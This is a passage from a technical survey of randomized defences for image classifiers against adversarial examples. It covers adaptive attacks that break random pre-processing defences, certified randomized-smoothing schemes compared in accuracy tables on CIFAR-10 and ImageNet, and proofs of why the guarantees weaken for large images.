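| Random cropping | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 1,000 gradients, 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 200 gradients, 100% |
| Random activation pruning | 5,000 gradients, 100% | 500 gradients, 100% |

In the last two rows, the attacker may change each entry by up to 8 levels. For cropping, the limit is a root-mean-square change of about 13 levels.

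A standard attack does well here because its many small steps average out the randomness. In the example with the 60 per cent pixel, 100 steps of half a level, each based on one draw, move the pixel about 10 levels in the right direction, which is enough to reach the limit of 8. Random rotation by up to 90 degrees either way was no better as a defence. With 50 gradients per image, the attack fooled all of the ImageNet photographs whether it averaged or not.

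Averaging gradients over several random draws starts to help when the randomness is larger. Gao and colleagues tested a targeted attack, which tries to force one particular wrong label, against Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 on ImageNet. Using 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3 per cent of images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each, and on 34.8 per cent when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

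BaRT uses much more randomness than resizing, and it went unbroken for three years. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues broke it with an attack that averaged the network's class scores over random draws and used a momentum-based optimizer. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* had already reported in 2018 that adaptive attacks defeated all three randomized pre-processing defences it tested, including the one it proposed.

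### A score that fell from 62 to 11 per cent

First-reported scores still need the same caution. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan introduced the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere", which needs no adversarial training and only one run of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with the official code and attacked it with changes of up to 8 levels per entry.

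The defence is only partly random. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds Gaussian noise to each before and after scaling it back up, and applies random shifts of position, contrast and colour. The rest is deterministic. Classifiers attached to several layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax rescales the scores, then discards the highest ones for each class. The released code keeps the third-highest.

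| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
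| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 points, and the first round of averaging over draws lowered it by another 5. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from a deterministic step that hid the gradient. The next row changes several things at once, so it's unclear how much of its 16-point drop came from the extra draws. The test used only 100 images per data set, which leaves an uncertainty of several points, but that is too small to explain the gap from the original figures.

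A simple check would have shown that the evaluation was weak. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one for only 60 per cent of images.

The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug, found by Fort, that allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished adversarial examples to disk and checked their size and effect with a separate program. Few of the other uncertified schemes have been checked this carefully, and the scores for randomized discretization under adaptive attack still come from its designers.

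### Training that removes the protection

Ordinary networks classify transformed images poorly, so the defender usually retrains the network on transformed images until it gives the same label whichever transformation is drawn. Gao and colleagues argue that this undoes the defence. If the network gives an image the same label under every transformation as it does without one, an attack that fools it without the transformations also fools it with them.

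*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* works through an example in which each input is a single number. The two classes are normally distributed around −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker may shift an input by up to 1. The best classifier uses the sign of the input. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Retraining moves the boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate, and a vote over many draws removes the remaining noise. The first two columns of figures come from the paper's appendix, and the last is their product.

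| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Share of correct answers that survive the attack (%) | Correct under attack, out of all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Random number added | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| Random number added, boundary retrained | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |
| Retrained, with a majority vote | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |

In the middle column, each step that restores clean accuracy lowers the surviving share, and Gao and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds throughout their setting. The last column shows that the defence never improved accuracy under attack. The surviving share rose only because the classifier gave fewer correct answers before the attack. When the attacker can shift inputs by at most 0.5, the defence lowers accuracy under attack from 69 per cent to 61 per cent, or to 64 per cent after retraining.

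Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They applied up to six BaRT transformations to images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and classified each image by a vote over 500 draws. Before retraining, the transformations lowered both clean accuracy and the attack's success rate. Retraining brought clean accuracy back above 90 per cent, but the same attack then succeeded on nearly every image.

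### Does the argument apply to Gaussian noise?

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.5. Before retraining, targeted attacks almost never succeeded once σ reached 0.3. After retraining, they succeeded much more often, but the effect of retraining was weaker than with BaRT, and the defence still gave some protection.

This experiment provides little evidence about smoothing's guarantee, because the attacks were far larger than the radius smoothing can certify. Changing every entry of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 12.2, while the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.5 is 1.9.

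Within the certified range, by contrast, a network that is less affected by the noise has a stronger guarantee. If training raises the share of noisy copies that get the right label from 70 to 90 per cent, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.26 to 0.64.

The difference comes from what the randomness does to the attacker's change. Every resized copy of an attacked photograph still contains the change, so a network can be perfectly invariant to resizing and remain as vulnerable as before. Gaussian noise can turn any image into any other, although large changes are very unlikely. A network perfectly invariant to the noise would therefore give every image the same label, which would make it useless. Randomized ablation works like Gaussian noise in this respect, because most draws hide a change to a few pixels.

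The one-number example also shows that smoothing can certify a classifier's robustness without adding to it. With σ = 1 and no shift in the mean, an input of 0.8 stays positive on 78.8 per cent of noisy draws, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.8, exactly the distance to the boundary. The vote leaves the classifier unchanged, so the certified robustness was already there. Gao and colleagues exempt smoothing from their criticism when its purpose is to certify.

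Some newer randomized networks have a robustness certificate built in. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, note that attacks that average over internal noise have often defeated uncertified random defences. Their network, HyCAS, combines random filters and random attention noise with Lipschitz layers. Its class scores, averaged over the randomness, have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 in ℓ2, so when the top two scores differ by 3, the prediction is certified within a radius of 0.75. They report that HyCAS improves accuracy under attack by up to about 3 per cent over earlier defences.

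### Fixing the random seed

If fresh randomness protects a network, reusing the same random numbers for every input should remove the protection. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with three defences that use continuous noise. For Gaussian smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies of the image. The two versions were also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise and then adjusts the image to make it more likely under an energy-based model, which scores how plausible an image is.

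The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its accuracy under attack was 88 per cent with fresh noise and 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83 per cent, and three patterns matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise, but the 21-point gap between fresh and fixed noise still needs explaining. Varying the noise may make the model more robust, or it may only have interfered with the attack. The second seems more likely, because two fixed patterns should be little obstacle to an attacker who averages over both.

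Live randomness also helps an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. A defence that is right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of being right 100 times in a row. In experiments by Lucas and colleagues, random smoothing was less robust than the fixed version against this kind of attacker, even with 100 noisy copies per vote.

A defender can also use randomness only during training. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, trained small networks on a graphics processor at reduced voltage, which causes random errors in its arithmetic. The trained networks ran at normal voltage and were deterministic. They were more accurate under a 100-step gradient attack than networks trained normally, although the gain was smaller for the largest network.

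### Attackers who can only send queries

Many networks run behind an online service, where an attacker can send images and see the answers but cannot compute gradients. If the service returns a probability for each class, the attacker can use a method such as the Square attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps each one that lowers the probability of the correct class. Small random variations in the probabilities make it harder to tell which changes lowered it.

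Suppose a change lowers the correct class's score by 0.01, and the defender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every score. An attacker who compares one noisy score from before the change with one from after it misjudges whether the score fell 36 per cent of the time. Sending each image 25 times and averaging the scores reduces this to 4 per cent, so the attack is still possible but takes 25 times as many queries. Gao and colleagues agree that random pre-processing hinders an attacker with few queries. They add that an attacker may be able to work out which transformations the service uses and then average over them on another machine, unless the defender keeps changing them.

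Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether randomness is the right defence, though they share an author and so aren't wholly independent. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the network's raw class scores by a random factor before converting them to probabilities. With raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top class's reported probability is 67 per cent if the factor is 0.5, 87 per cent if it is 1 and 98 per cent if it is 2. The top class never changes, so the defence doesn't reduce accuracy.

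They report that it improves robustness against the Square attack by up to 80 per cent and does better than other random defences against attackers who average. To show the weakness of a fixed rule, they also broke AAA, a deterministic defence that reshapes the scores to lead attackers in the wrong direction. Their attack reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, which raised the success rate by more than 35 per cent.

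Averaging may not be the best attack on random scaling, however. The differences between the logarithms of the reported probabilities equal the differences between the raw scores, multiplied by the unknown factor. Dividing the gap between the first and second classes by the gap between the first and third cancels the factor. This ratio is 0.5 in the example, and it is zero exactly when the top two classes tie. An attacker who receives three or more precise probabilities could minimize this ratio without having to average out any randomness.

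*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) argues against random outputs because a determined attacker can average them or send more queries. Its deterministic method changes the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. The method keeps the top class and limits the total distortion of the probabilities. The paper reports better robustness than earlier defences against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of clean accuracy. The defender has to compute gradients of the network, which takes more computation per query than multiplying by a random number. AAA's failure is also a reason for caution, since an attacker can adapt to a fixed rule.

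Neither method hinders an attacker who uses only the label, because both leave the top class unchanged. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this about their own defence, but argue that such attacks typically need thousands of queries instead of dozens. Randomizing the input would also make the labels of images near the decision boundary vary, but then an attacker could resubmit the same image until the service misclassifies it.

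## How much accuracy do the certified schemes keep on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet?

Unlike random transformations, certified schemes have proven accuracy figures, mostly for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes. These figures depend on several choices besides the type of noise.

### What lies behind a published figure

Researchers usually train classifiers at several noise levels and report the best certified accuracy at each radius, so neighbouring figures often come from different classifiers. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using σ = 0.25, and 37 per cent at a radius of 1, using σ = 0.5. Neither classifier achieves both figures. With 100,000 samples, the σ = 0.25 classifier cannot certify any radius above 0.95, so its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is zero. In the tables below, the clean accuracy in brackets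 is for the same classifier as the certified accuracy beside it.

Many papers certify only a sample of images. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images, so their 49 per cent figure for ImageNet is uncertain by about four points either way. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) tested 100 ImageNet images in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, so their best figure, 74 per cent, is uncertain by nearly nine points either way.

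Because their networks are much larger, recent systems often use 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest radius that Gaussian noise can certify from 3.81σ to 3.20σ.

### Converting between norms

A radius of 16 pixels and an ℓ2 radius of 1 describe different sets of attacks, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. The table gives the size of five changes in each norm.

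| Change to a colour image | ℓ0, in entries | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 16 pixels from black to white | 48 | 48 | 6.93 |
| 1,000 entries by 8 levels each | 1,000 | 31.4 | 0.99 |
| Every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by one level | 3,072 | 12.0 | 0.22 |

A Gaussian certificate of radius 1 covers the last two changes but does not cover rewriting even one pixel. An ablation certificate for 16 pixels covers the first three changes but not the last two. Cohen and colleagues write that a perturbation of size 1 could change "one pixel by 255", but they count each colour entry as a pixel.

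An ℓ2 certificate also covers every ℓ1 change of the same size, but converting an ℓ1 certificate to ℓ2 gives a much smaller radius. An ℓ1 radius of 4 allows a total change of 1,020 brightness levels, which on stored images covers every ℓ2 change up to √1,020/255, or about 0.125. An ablation certificate for 16 pixels guarantees even less in ℓ2, because it doesn't cover changing 17 pixels by one level each, which has an ℓ2 size of only 0.016.

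### ℓ0: replacing or hiding pixels

Lee and colleagues compared pixel replacement with Gaussian noise on ImageNet. They used the same ResNet-50 and training procedure as Cohen and colleagues, changed only the noise, and drew 100,000 samples per image. They converted the Gaussian ℓ2 radii into numbers of changed entries. The ablation figures come from a separate experiment by Levine and Feizi.

| Scheme | Year | 1 entry | 2 entries | 3 entries (any one pixel) | 6 entries (any two pixels) | 16 pixels |
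|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2019 | 37.2 | 29.2 | 22.6 | 15.4 | Not reported |
| Replacement | 2019 | 53.8 | 39.4 | 33.8 | 19.0 | Not reported |
| Ablation | 2019 | At least 50 | At least 50 | At least 50 | At least 50 | At least 50 |

The row for ablation follows from ablation's median certified radius of 16 pixels, the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50 per cent.

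Changing only the noise, from Gaussian to replacement, raised certified accuracy by 16.6 points at a radius of one entry and by 3.6 points at a radius of six. Ablation has a larger advantage, partly because it treats a colour pixel as one unit instead of three entries. There must be another cause, because ablation also had twice the median radius of replacement on greyscale digits, where each pixel has one value.

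An undefended ResNet-50 reaches 76.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The replacement classifier certifies 53.8 per cent of images against a change to one entry, so it loses at most 22 points of clean accuracy, because clean accuracy is never below certified accuracy. Ablation loses at most 26 points. The Gaussian-noise classifier with σ = 0.5, which also certifies one entry, has a clean accuracy of 57 per cent, a loss of 19 points.

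### ℓ1: Laplace, uniform and splitting noise

Levine and Feizi repeated the uniform-noise experiments of Yang and colleagues and tested splitting noise under conditions as closely matched as possible. They trained each classifier once with ordinary training, which uses noisy images with their correct labels, and once with stability training, which also penalizes the network when its output for a noisy copy differs from its output for the clean image. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. The Laplace figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, which compared older schemes again in 2026.

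| Scheme | Year | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | 2020 | 60.4 | 38.8 | 16.3 | 7.1 | Not reported |
| Uniform noise | 2020 | 70.5 (84.0) | 58.4 (78.7) | 43.2 (73.1) | 26.0 (62.5) | 17.1 (53.4) |
| Uniform noise, stability training | 2020 | 71.1 (78.8) | 60.4 (74.3) | 47.1 (63.3) | 38.6 (57.5) | 27.1 (57.5) |
| Splitting noise | 2021 | 72.3 (81.5) | 63.1 (77.9) | 51.3 (68.0) | 42.7 (65.4) | 33.6 (65.4) |
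| Splitting noise, stability training | 2021 | 71.2 (79.0) | 61.0 (71.3) | 49.4 (64.3) | 42.7 (57.2) | 36.5 (55.0) |

Splitting noise improves certified accuracy over uniform noise by less than two points at a radius of 0.5 and by more than nine at a radius of 4. With ordinary training at radius 4, it raises certified accuracy from 17.1 to 33.6 per cent and clean accuracy by 12 points. Both classifiers use the same noise level in that comparison, λ = 6.06, so the whole gain comes from the type of noise and the exact vote.

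Reporting only the best certified accuracy at each radius can hide a large loss of clean accuracy. At radius 3, splitting noise certifies 42.66 per cent of images with ordinary training and 42.67 per cent with stability training, a difference of one image in 10,000. A table of best results would list the stability-trained classifier, although its clean accuracy is eight points lower.

Undefended networks of this kind label about 94 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. On clean images, the splitting-noise classifier that does best at radius 0.5 is about 12 points less accurate than that, and the ordinarily trained one used at radii 3 and 4 is nearly 29 points less accurate. These two classifiers run the network 662 and 3,091 times per image, respectively, compared with 100,000 times for uniform noise.

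On ImageNet, the 2026 comparison gives the following certified accuracies for the older schemes.

| Scheme | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | 47.1 | 39.7 | 26.5 | 18.2 |
| Uniform noise | 53.6 | 48.2 | 37.7 | 30.8 |

Levine and Feizi also tested on ImageNet at three noise levels, and splitting noise did better than uniform noise at all of them. Stability training seemed to lower its clean accuracy when the noise was strong.

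### A 2026 comparison that leaves out splitting noise

The 2026 comparison lists uniform noise as the strongest earlier ℓ1 scheme, with certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 69.8 per cent at radius 0.5 and 29.2 per cent at radius 3. These figures are close to Levine and Feizi's results for uniform noise with ordinary training. The comparison omits splitting noise, which had certified 42.7 per cent at radius 3 five years earlier, so it understates the accuracy of the older methods at that radius by more than 13 points.

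Some of its figures also look unreliable. With uniform noise and a network trained without noise, certified accuracy is 9.2 per cent at radius 1.5 and 10.6 per cent at radius 2. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius if each figure is the best over the same set of noise levels, so the increase suggests an error of at least about one percentage point.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* proposes the method with the highest accuracy in the comparison, 86.1 per cent at radius 0.5 and 81.0 per cent at radius 3 with uniform noise. The method draws its 100,000 samples from a distribution based on the local linear approximation, rather than by running the network on noisy images. Its confidence bound accounts for the sampling error but not for the error of the approximation.

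The paper's ℓ2 results suggest that this error is large. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the new method correctly classifies 85.4 per cent of images with a certificate of radius 0, using a ResNet-110 trained without noise. Ordinary smoothing, which samples the network's actual votes, gives 8.4 per cent for a network also trained without noise. If the two networks are the same, as the description suggests, then for at least 77 per cent of all the images, the new method reports a majority for the correct class but sampling 100,000 noisy copies does not find one. Its figures therefore cannot count as certified accuracies of the smoothed network.

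### ℓ2: Gaussian noise with better networks

Almost all progress in ℓ2 since 2019 has come from changing the base classifier while keeping Gaussian noise and the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues. Their 2019 version trains a network directly on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead places a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The radius formula still applies, with the two networks together as the base classifier.

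Carlini and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to remove Gaussian noise in many small steps and at a whole range of noise levels. For each noisy copy, the defender does the following:

1. Find the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, and rescale the noisy copy to the brightness range the model expects there. For σ = 0.5, this means multiplying it by 0.89.
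2. Let the model predict the noise, and subtract it in a single step.
3. Classify the cleaned picture.

Denoising in the usual many steps would take longer and let errors accumulate. The cleaned picture still differs from the original by σ times the error in the predicted noise, so this error matters most when the noise is strong. The ready-made classifier was not trained on pictures with such errors, so its accuracy falls. Carlini and colleagues reduced the problem by training the classifier further on denoised pictures.

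Hedayatnia and colleagues look for the noise that causes the worst errors. In training, they draw noise for each image, change it slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's error, and train on the denoised image. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets. The three lower rows are as Hedayatnia and colleagues list them.

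| Base classifier | Year | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise | 2019 | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 19 (44) | 12 (44) |
| Diffusion denoiser, ready-made classifier | 2022 | 62 (73) | 54 (73) | 30 (59) | 13 (59) |
| The same, classifier trained on denoised images | 2022 | 68 (76) | 59 (76) | 39 (67) | 22 (67) |
| The same, classifier trained on the worst noise | 2025 | 74 (79) | 64 (79) | 40 (68) | 29 (68) |

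One entry in the top row differs from the source. Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists σ = 0.5 and 57 per cent clean accuracy for radius 2, but 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.91. The result must come from their σ = 1 classifier, which has 44 per cent clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose by 25 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, with no change in the noise distribution. The 2019 system used a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters (adjustable weights), and ran it 100,000 times per image. The 2025 system uses a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million, and runs both 10,000 times per image.

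The large classifier is considerably more accurate without noise, so its clean accuracy of 79 per cent is a loss, even though it is higher than that of an undefended ResNet-50. The 2019 classifiers lose 9 points relative to the undefended ResNet-50 at σ = 0.25, 19 at σ = 0.5 and 32 at σ = 1.

### What the denoiser adds on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 results let us separate the effect of the denoiser from that of the classifier behind it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used the same type of diffusion denoiser as Hedayatnia and colleagues, but with a vision transformer of 87 million parameters instead of the small ResNet-110. Its row below gives the best of three fixed noise levels.

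| Base classifier | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 trained on noise (2019) | 43.0 (75.0) | 32.0 (65.0) | 22.0 (66.0) |
| Denoiser, ready-made ResNet-110 | 45.2 (78.4) | 30.6 (62.0) | 23.0 (62.0) |
| Denoiser, ready-made transformer | 57.0 (86.6) | 38.2 (73.5) | 28.6 (73.5) |
| Denoiser, ResNet-110 trained on denoised images | 57.0 (79.0) | 48.8 (72.8) | 42.8 (72.8) |
| Denoiser, ResNet-110 trained on the worst noise | 62.8 (75.2) | 54.6 (75.2) | 46.6 (75.2) |
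| SmoothAdv, no denoiser (2019) | 63.4 (80.1) | 51.9 (80.1) | 39.6 (62.2) |

With a ready-made ResNet-110, the denoiser gives about the same certified accuracy as training the network on noisy images. Replacing the ResNet-110 with the transformer adds 12 points at radius 0.5, and training the smaller network on denoised images adds the same amount. The denoiser's main benefit is that it lets a defender use a large classifier that others have already trained.

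SmoothAdv, a 2019 training method that attacks the smoothed classifier during training, still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues took many of the older figures from the original papers, so differences between these rows may not come only from the method. Their own results come from 500 images, so the 0.6-point gap between SmoothAdv and their method is too small to show which is better.

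A better base classifier can outweigh a better-suited noise distribution. Gaussian systems can compete in ℓ1 because an ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ1 changes. On ImageNet, the 2025 Gaussian system certifies 74 per cent at radius 0.5, against 53.6 for uniform noise with a much older network. The gap narrows to 40 against 37.7 per cent at radius 2, and at radius 3 uniform noise is slightly ahead, with 30.8 per cent against 29. On CIFAR-10, splitting noise still leads at radius 1, with 63.1 per cent against 46.6 for the Gaussian system.

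### Choosing the noise level for each image

A defender who uses one σ for all images must choose between accuracy at small radii and accuracy at large radii, and the best σ varies widely from image to image. Using the σ that gives each image the largest radius would invalidate the certificate, because an attacked copy of the image might get a different σ and the Gaussian theorem applies only to votes taken with the same σ.

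Sun and colleagues prove that σ may vary from image to image if it is constant within the certified radius. They guarantee this with a second smoothed classifier:

1. The first network takes a vote over noisy copies to select σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The usual formula gives a radius within which this choice cannot change.
2. The main classifier takes a vote with the selected σ and gets its own radius.
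3. The certified radius is the smaller of the two. Each step uses half of the permitted error rate.

If the choice of σ is certified up to 0.9 and the label up to 1.2, the image's radius is 0.9. The table shows the results for ImageNet, where the list contains 0.5 and 1. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries the largest σ first and moves to a smaller one when certification fails.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
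|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5, ready-made classifier | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1, ready-made classifier | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, after further training | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Sun and colleagues, after further training | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. But the classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 beats their method at all three radii without further training. Their method does better only at radii above 1.6, which the fixed classifier cannot certify with 10,000 samples.

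The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies 49.5 per cent and the adaptive method 45.3. At radius 1.75, a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing, while the adaptive method certifies 8.8 per cent and a fixed σ of 1 certifies 7.3. The second certificate, for the network that selects σ, probably explains part of the adaptive method's losses at small radii. That network must work under noise at least as strong as the largest σ on the list, and its certified radius can be the smaller of the two.

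Certification with the extra vote also takes longer, averaging 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds for a fixed σ and 20.2 seconds for Multiscale.

### One attack on every scheme

Radii in different norms have no common scale, so the fairest way to compare the schemes is to fix an attack and count how many images each scheme certifies against it. An attacker who may rewrite any one colour pixel can change up to three entries, with an ℓ1 size of up to 3 and an ℓ2 size of up to 1.73. These are the results for ImageNet.

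| Scheme | Certificate needed | Images certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | ℓ1 radius 3 | 18.2 |
| Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 | ℓ2 radius 1.73 | 22.6 |
| Uniform noise | ℓ1 radius 3 | 30.8 |
| Replacement, ResNet-50 | 3 entries | 33.8 |
| Gaussian noise, denoiser and large classifier (2025) | ℓ2 radius 1.73 | At least 40 |
| Ablation | 1 pixel | At least 50 |

The 2025 figure is the certified accuracy at radius 2, so the accuracy at 1.73 may be higher. Ablation still leads, although it dates from 2019. Nobody in these comparisons has tested it with a base classifier as large as those used with Gaussian noise. Vision transformers raised certified accuracy considerably when the visible pixels formed a column.

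On CIFAR-10, splitting noise certifies 42.7 per cent of images against any change to a single pixel. The Gaussian classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested certify less than 10 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, even with the denoiser and the transformer.

The order reverses, and Gaussian noise does best, when an attacker may shift every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level. This change has an ℓ2 size of 0.22, which is within the radius of 0.25 at which the original Gaussian scheme of Cohen and colleagues certifies 61 per cent of images. Its ℓ1 size is 12, about twice the largest radius that splitting noise could certify at any noise level Levine and Feizi tested. Ablation and replacement offer no guarantee because the attack alters every pixel.

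## What keeps the guarantees from scaling to larger images and models?

A standard test attack shifts every pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. Its ℓ2 size can reach 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 photograph. With 100,000 noisy copies, Gaussian noise would need a σ of at least 3.2 to guarantee robustness to this attack on the photograph, which is more than three times the distance from black to white.

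### Why the noise must grow with the image

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. In 2020, three groups proved that changing the distribution cannot remove the problem for ℓ∞. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the shortest proof.

Suppose each of the d entries receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the base classifier looks only at the sum of all entries. Much of the noise cancels in the sum, so the sum's standard deviation is σ√d. An attacker who raises every entry by ε raises the sum by εd, which is ε√d/σ standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a shift of 8 levels, that is 3.5 standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and 24 on the photograph. A smoothing guarantee has to hold for every base classifier, including this one, so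 either the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d or σ grows in proportion to √d.

Kumar and colleagues prove that when the top class has probability 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.1, no independent, symmetric noise can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 2.24σ/√d. Gaussian noise reaches 1.28σ/√d in that case, so a better distribution with the same σ could increase the radius by a factor of at most 1.75. Uniform noise of half-width λ does much worse, with a limit of 2λ/d. To certify against a change of one brightness level in every entry of the photograph, λ would have to exceed 295 times the whole brightness range.

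The noise in different entries need not be independent, and Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a limit for any noise that the defender adds to the image. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the defender wants the answer to be safe whenever the top class leads by more than δ, whatever the base classifier. Then no permitted attack may shift the probability of any event by more than δ.
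2. Consider the noise along the direction of one attack, and let L be the attack's ℓ2 length. Any interval of length L in that direction can hold at most a share δ of the noise. The noise must therefore spread over at least 1/δ such intervals.
3. An ℓ∞ attacker has many long directions. Moving every entry up or down by ε gives a change of length ε√d, and when d is a power of two, the attacker can choose d sign patterns at right angles to each other. For two entries, they are (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε). For other values of d, there are at least half as many.
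4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared spreads along these directions add up. Their total is proportional to d × ε²d, so the average variance of one entry's noise is proportional to ε²d.

For ℓ2, every direction has length ε, and the same sum gives a variance per entry that is proportional to ε² and doesn't depend on image size.

These theorems describe how the required noise grows with image size, but their constants are loose. With δ = 0.5 and an attack of 8 levels on the photograph, the formula of Blum and colleagues gives a minimum standard deviation of only about 0.6. The result of Kumar and colleagues raises this minimum to 8.6 for independent noise, while Gaussian noise needs 18. A well-chosen dependent distribution could in principle do much better than Gaussian noise at this size, but its advantage could not keep growing with the image.

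### Do the limits apply to discrete noise?

Kumar and colleagues assume noise with continuous support, so their theorem as stated doesn't cover noise on a grid. The ℓ∞ proof of Blum and colleagues works unchanged for grid noise if ε is a whole number of levels, because it uses only attacks that move entries by exactly ε, up or down, and these stay on the grid. Their theorem seems to exclude grid noise because it assumes a guarantee against every small shift, including shifts of half a level, which grid noise can't protect against.

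Replacement, ablation and splitting schemes don't add noise that is independent of the image. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) covers them by allowing any rule that assigns a probability distribution to each image. It requires nearby images to have distributions similar enough that a clear majority on one remains a majority on the other. It also requires images at a distance of at least 1 to have distributions that some classifier can tell apart with a fixed advantage. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the certified ℓ∞ radius falls at least as fast as 1/√d, while the upper bound on the radius in ℓ1 and ℓ2 is a constant.

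The proof considers d changes, each of which turns a different entry from black to white. By the second property, each is detectable alone, and combining them with random signs makes the result roughly √d times as detectable. In ℓ∞, the combined change is no larger than a single one, so the permitted radius has to shrink by a factor of √d to keep it hidden. In ℓ1, the combined change is d times as large, so this argument doesn't force the radius to shrink.

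Splitting noise illustrates the ℓ∞ limit. A one-level change in every entry of the photograph has an ℓ1 size of 590, so λ would have to exceed 590 to guarantee the prediction against it. An average run would then give the network information about roughly 128 of the 150,528 entries, and an exact vote would take more than 301,000 runs.

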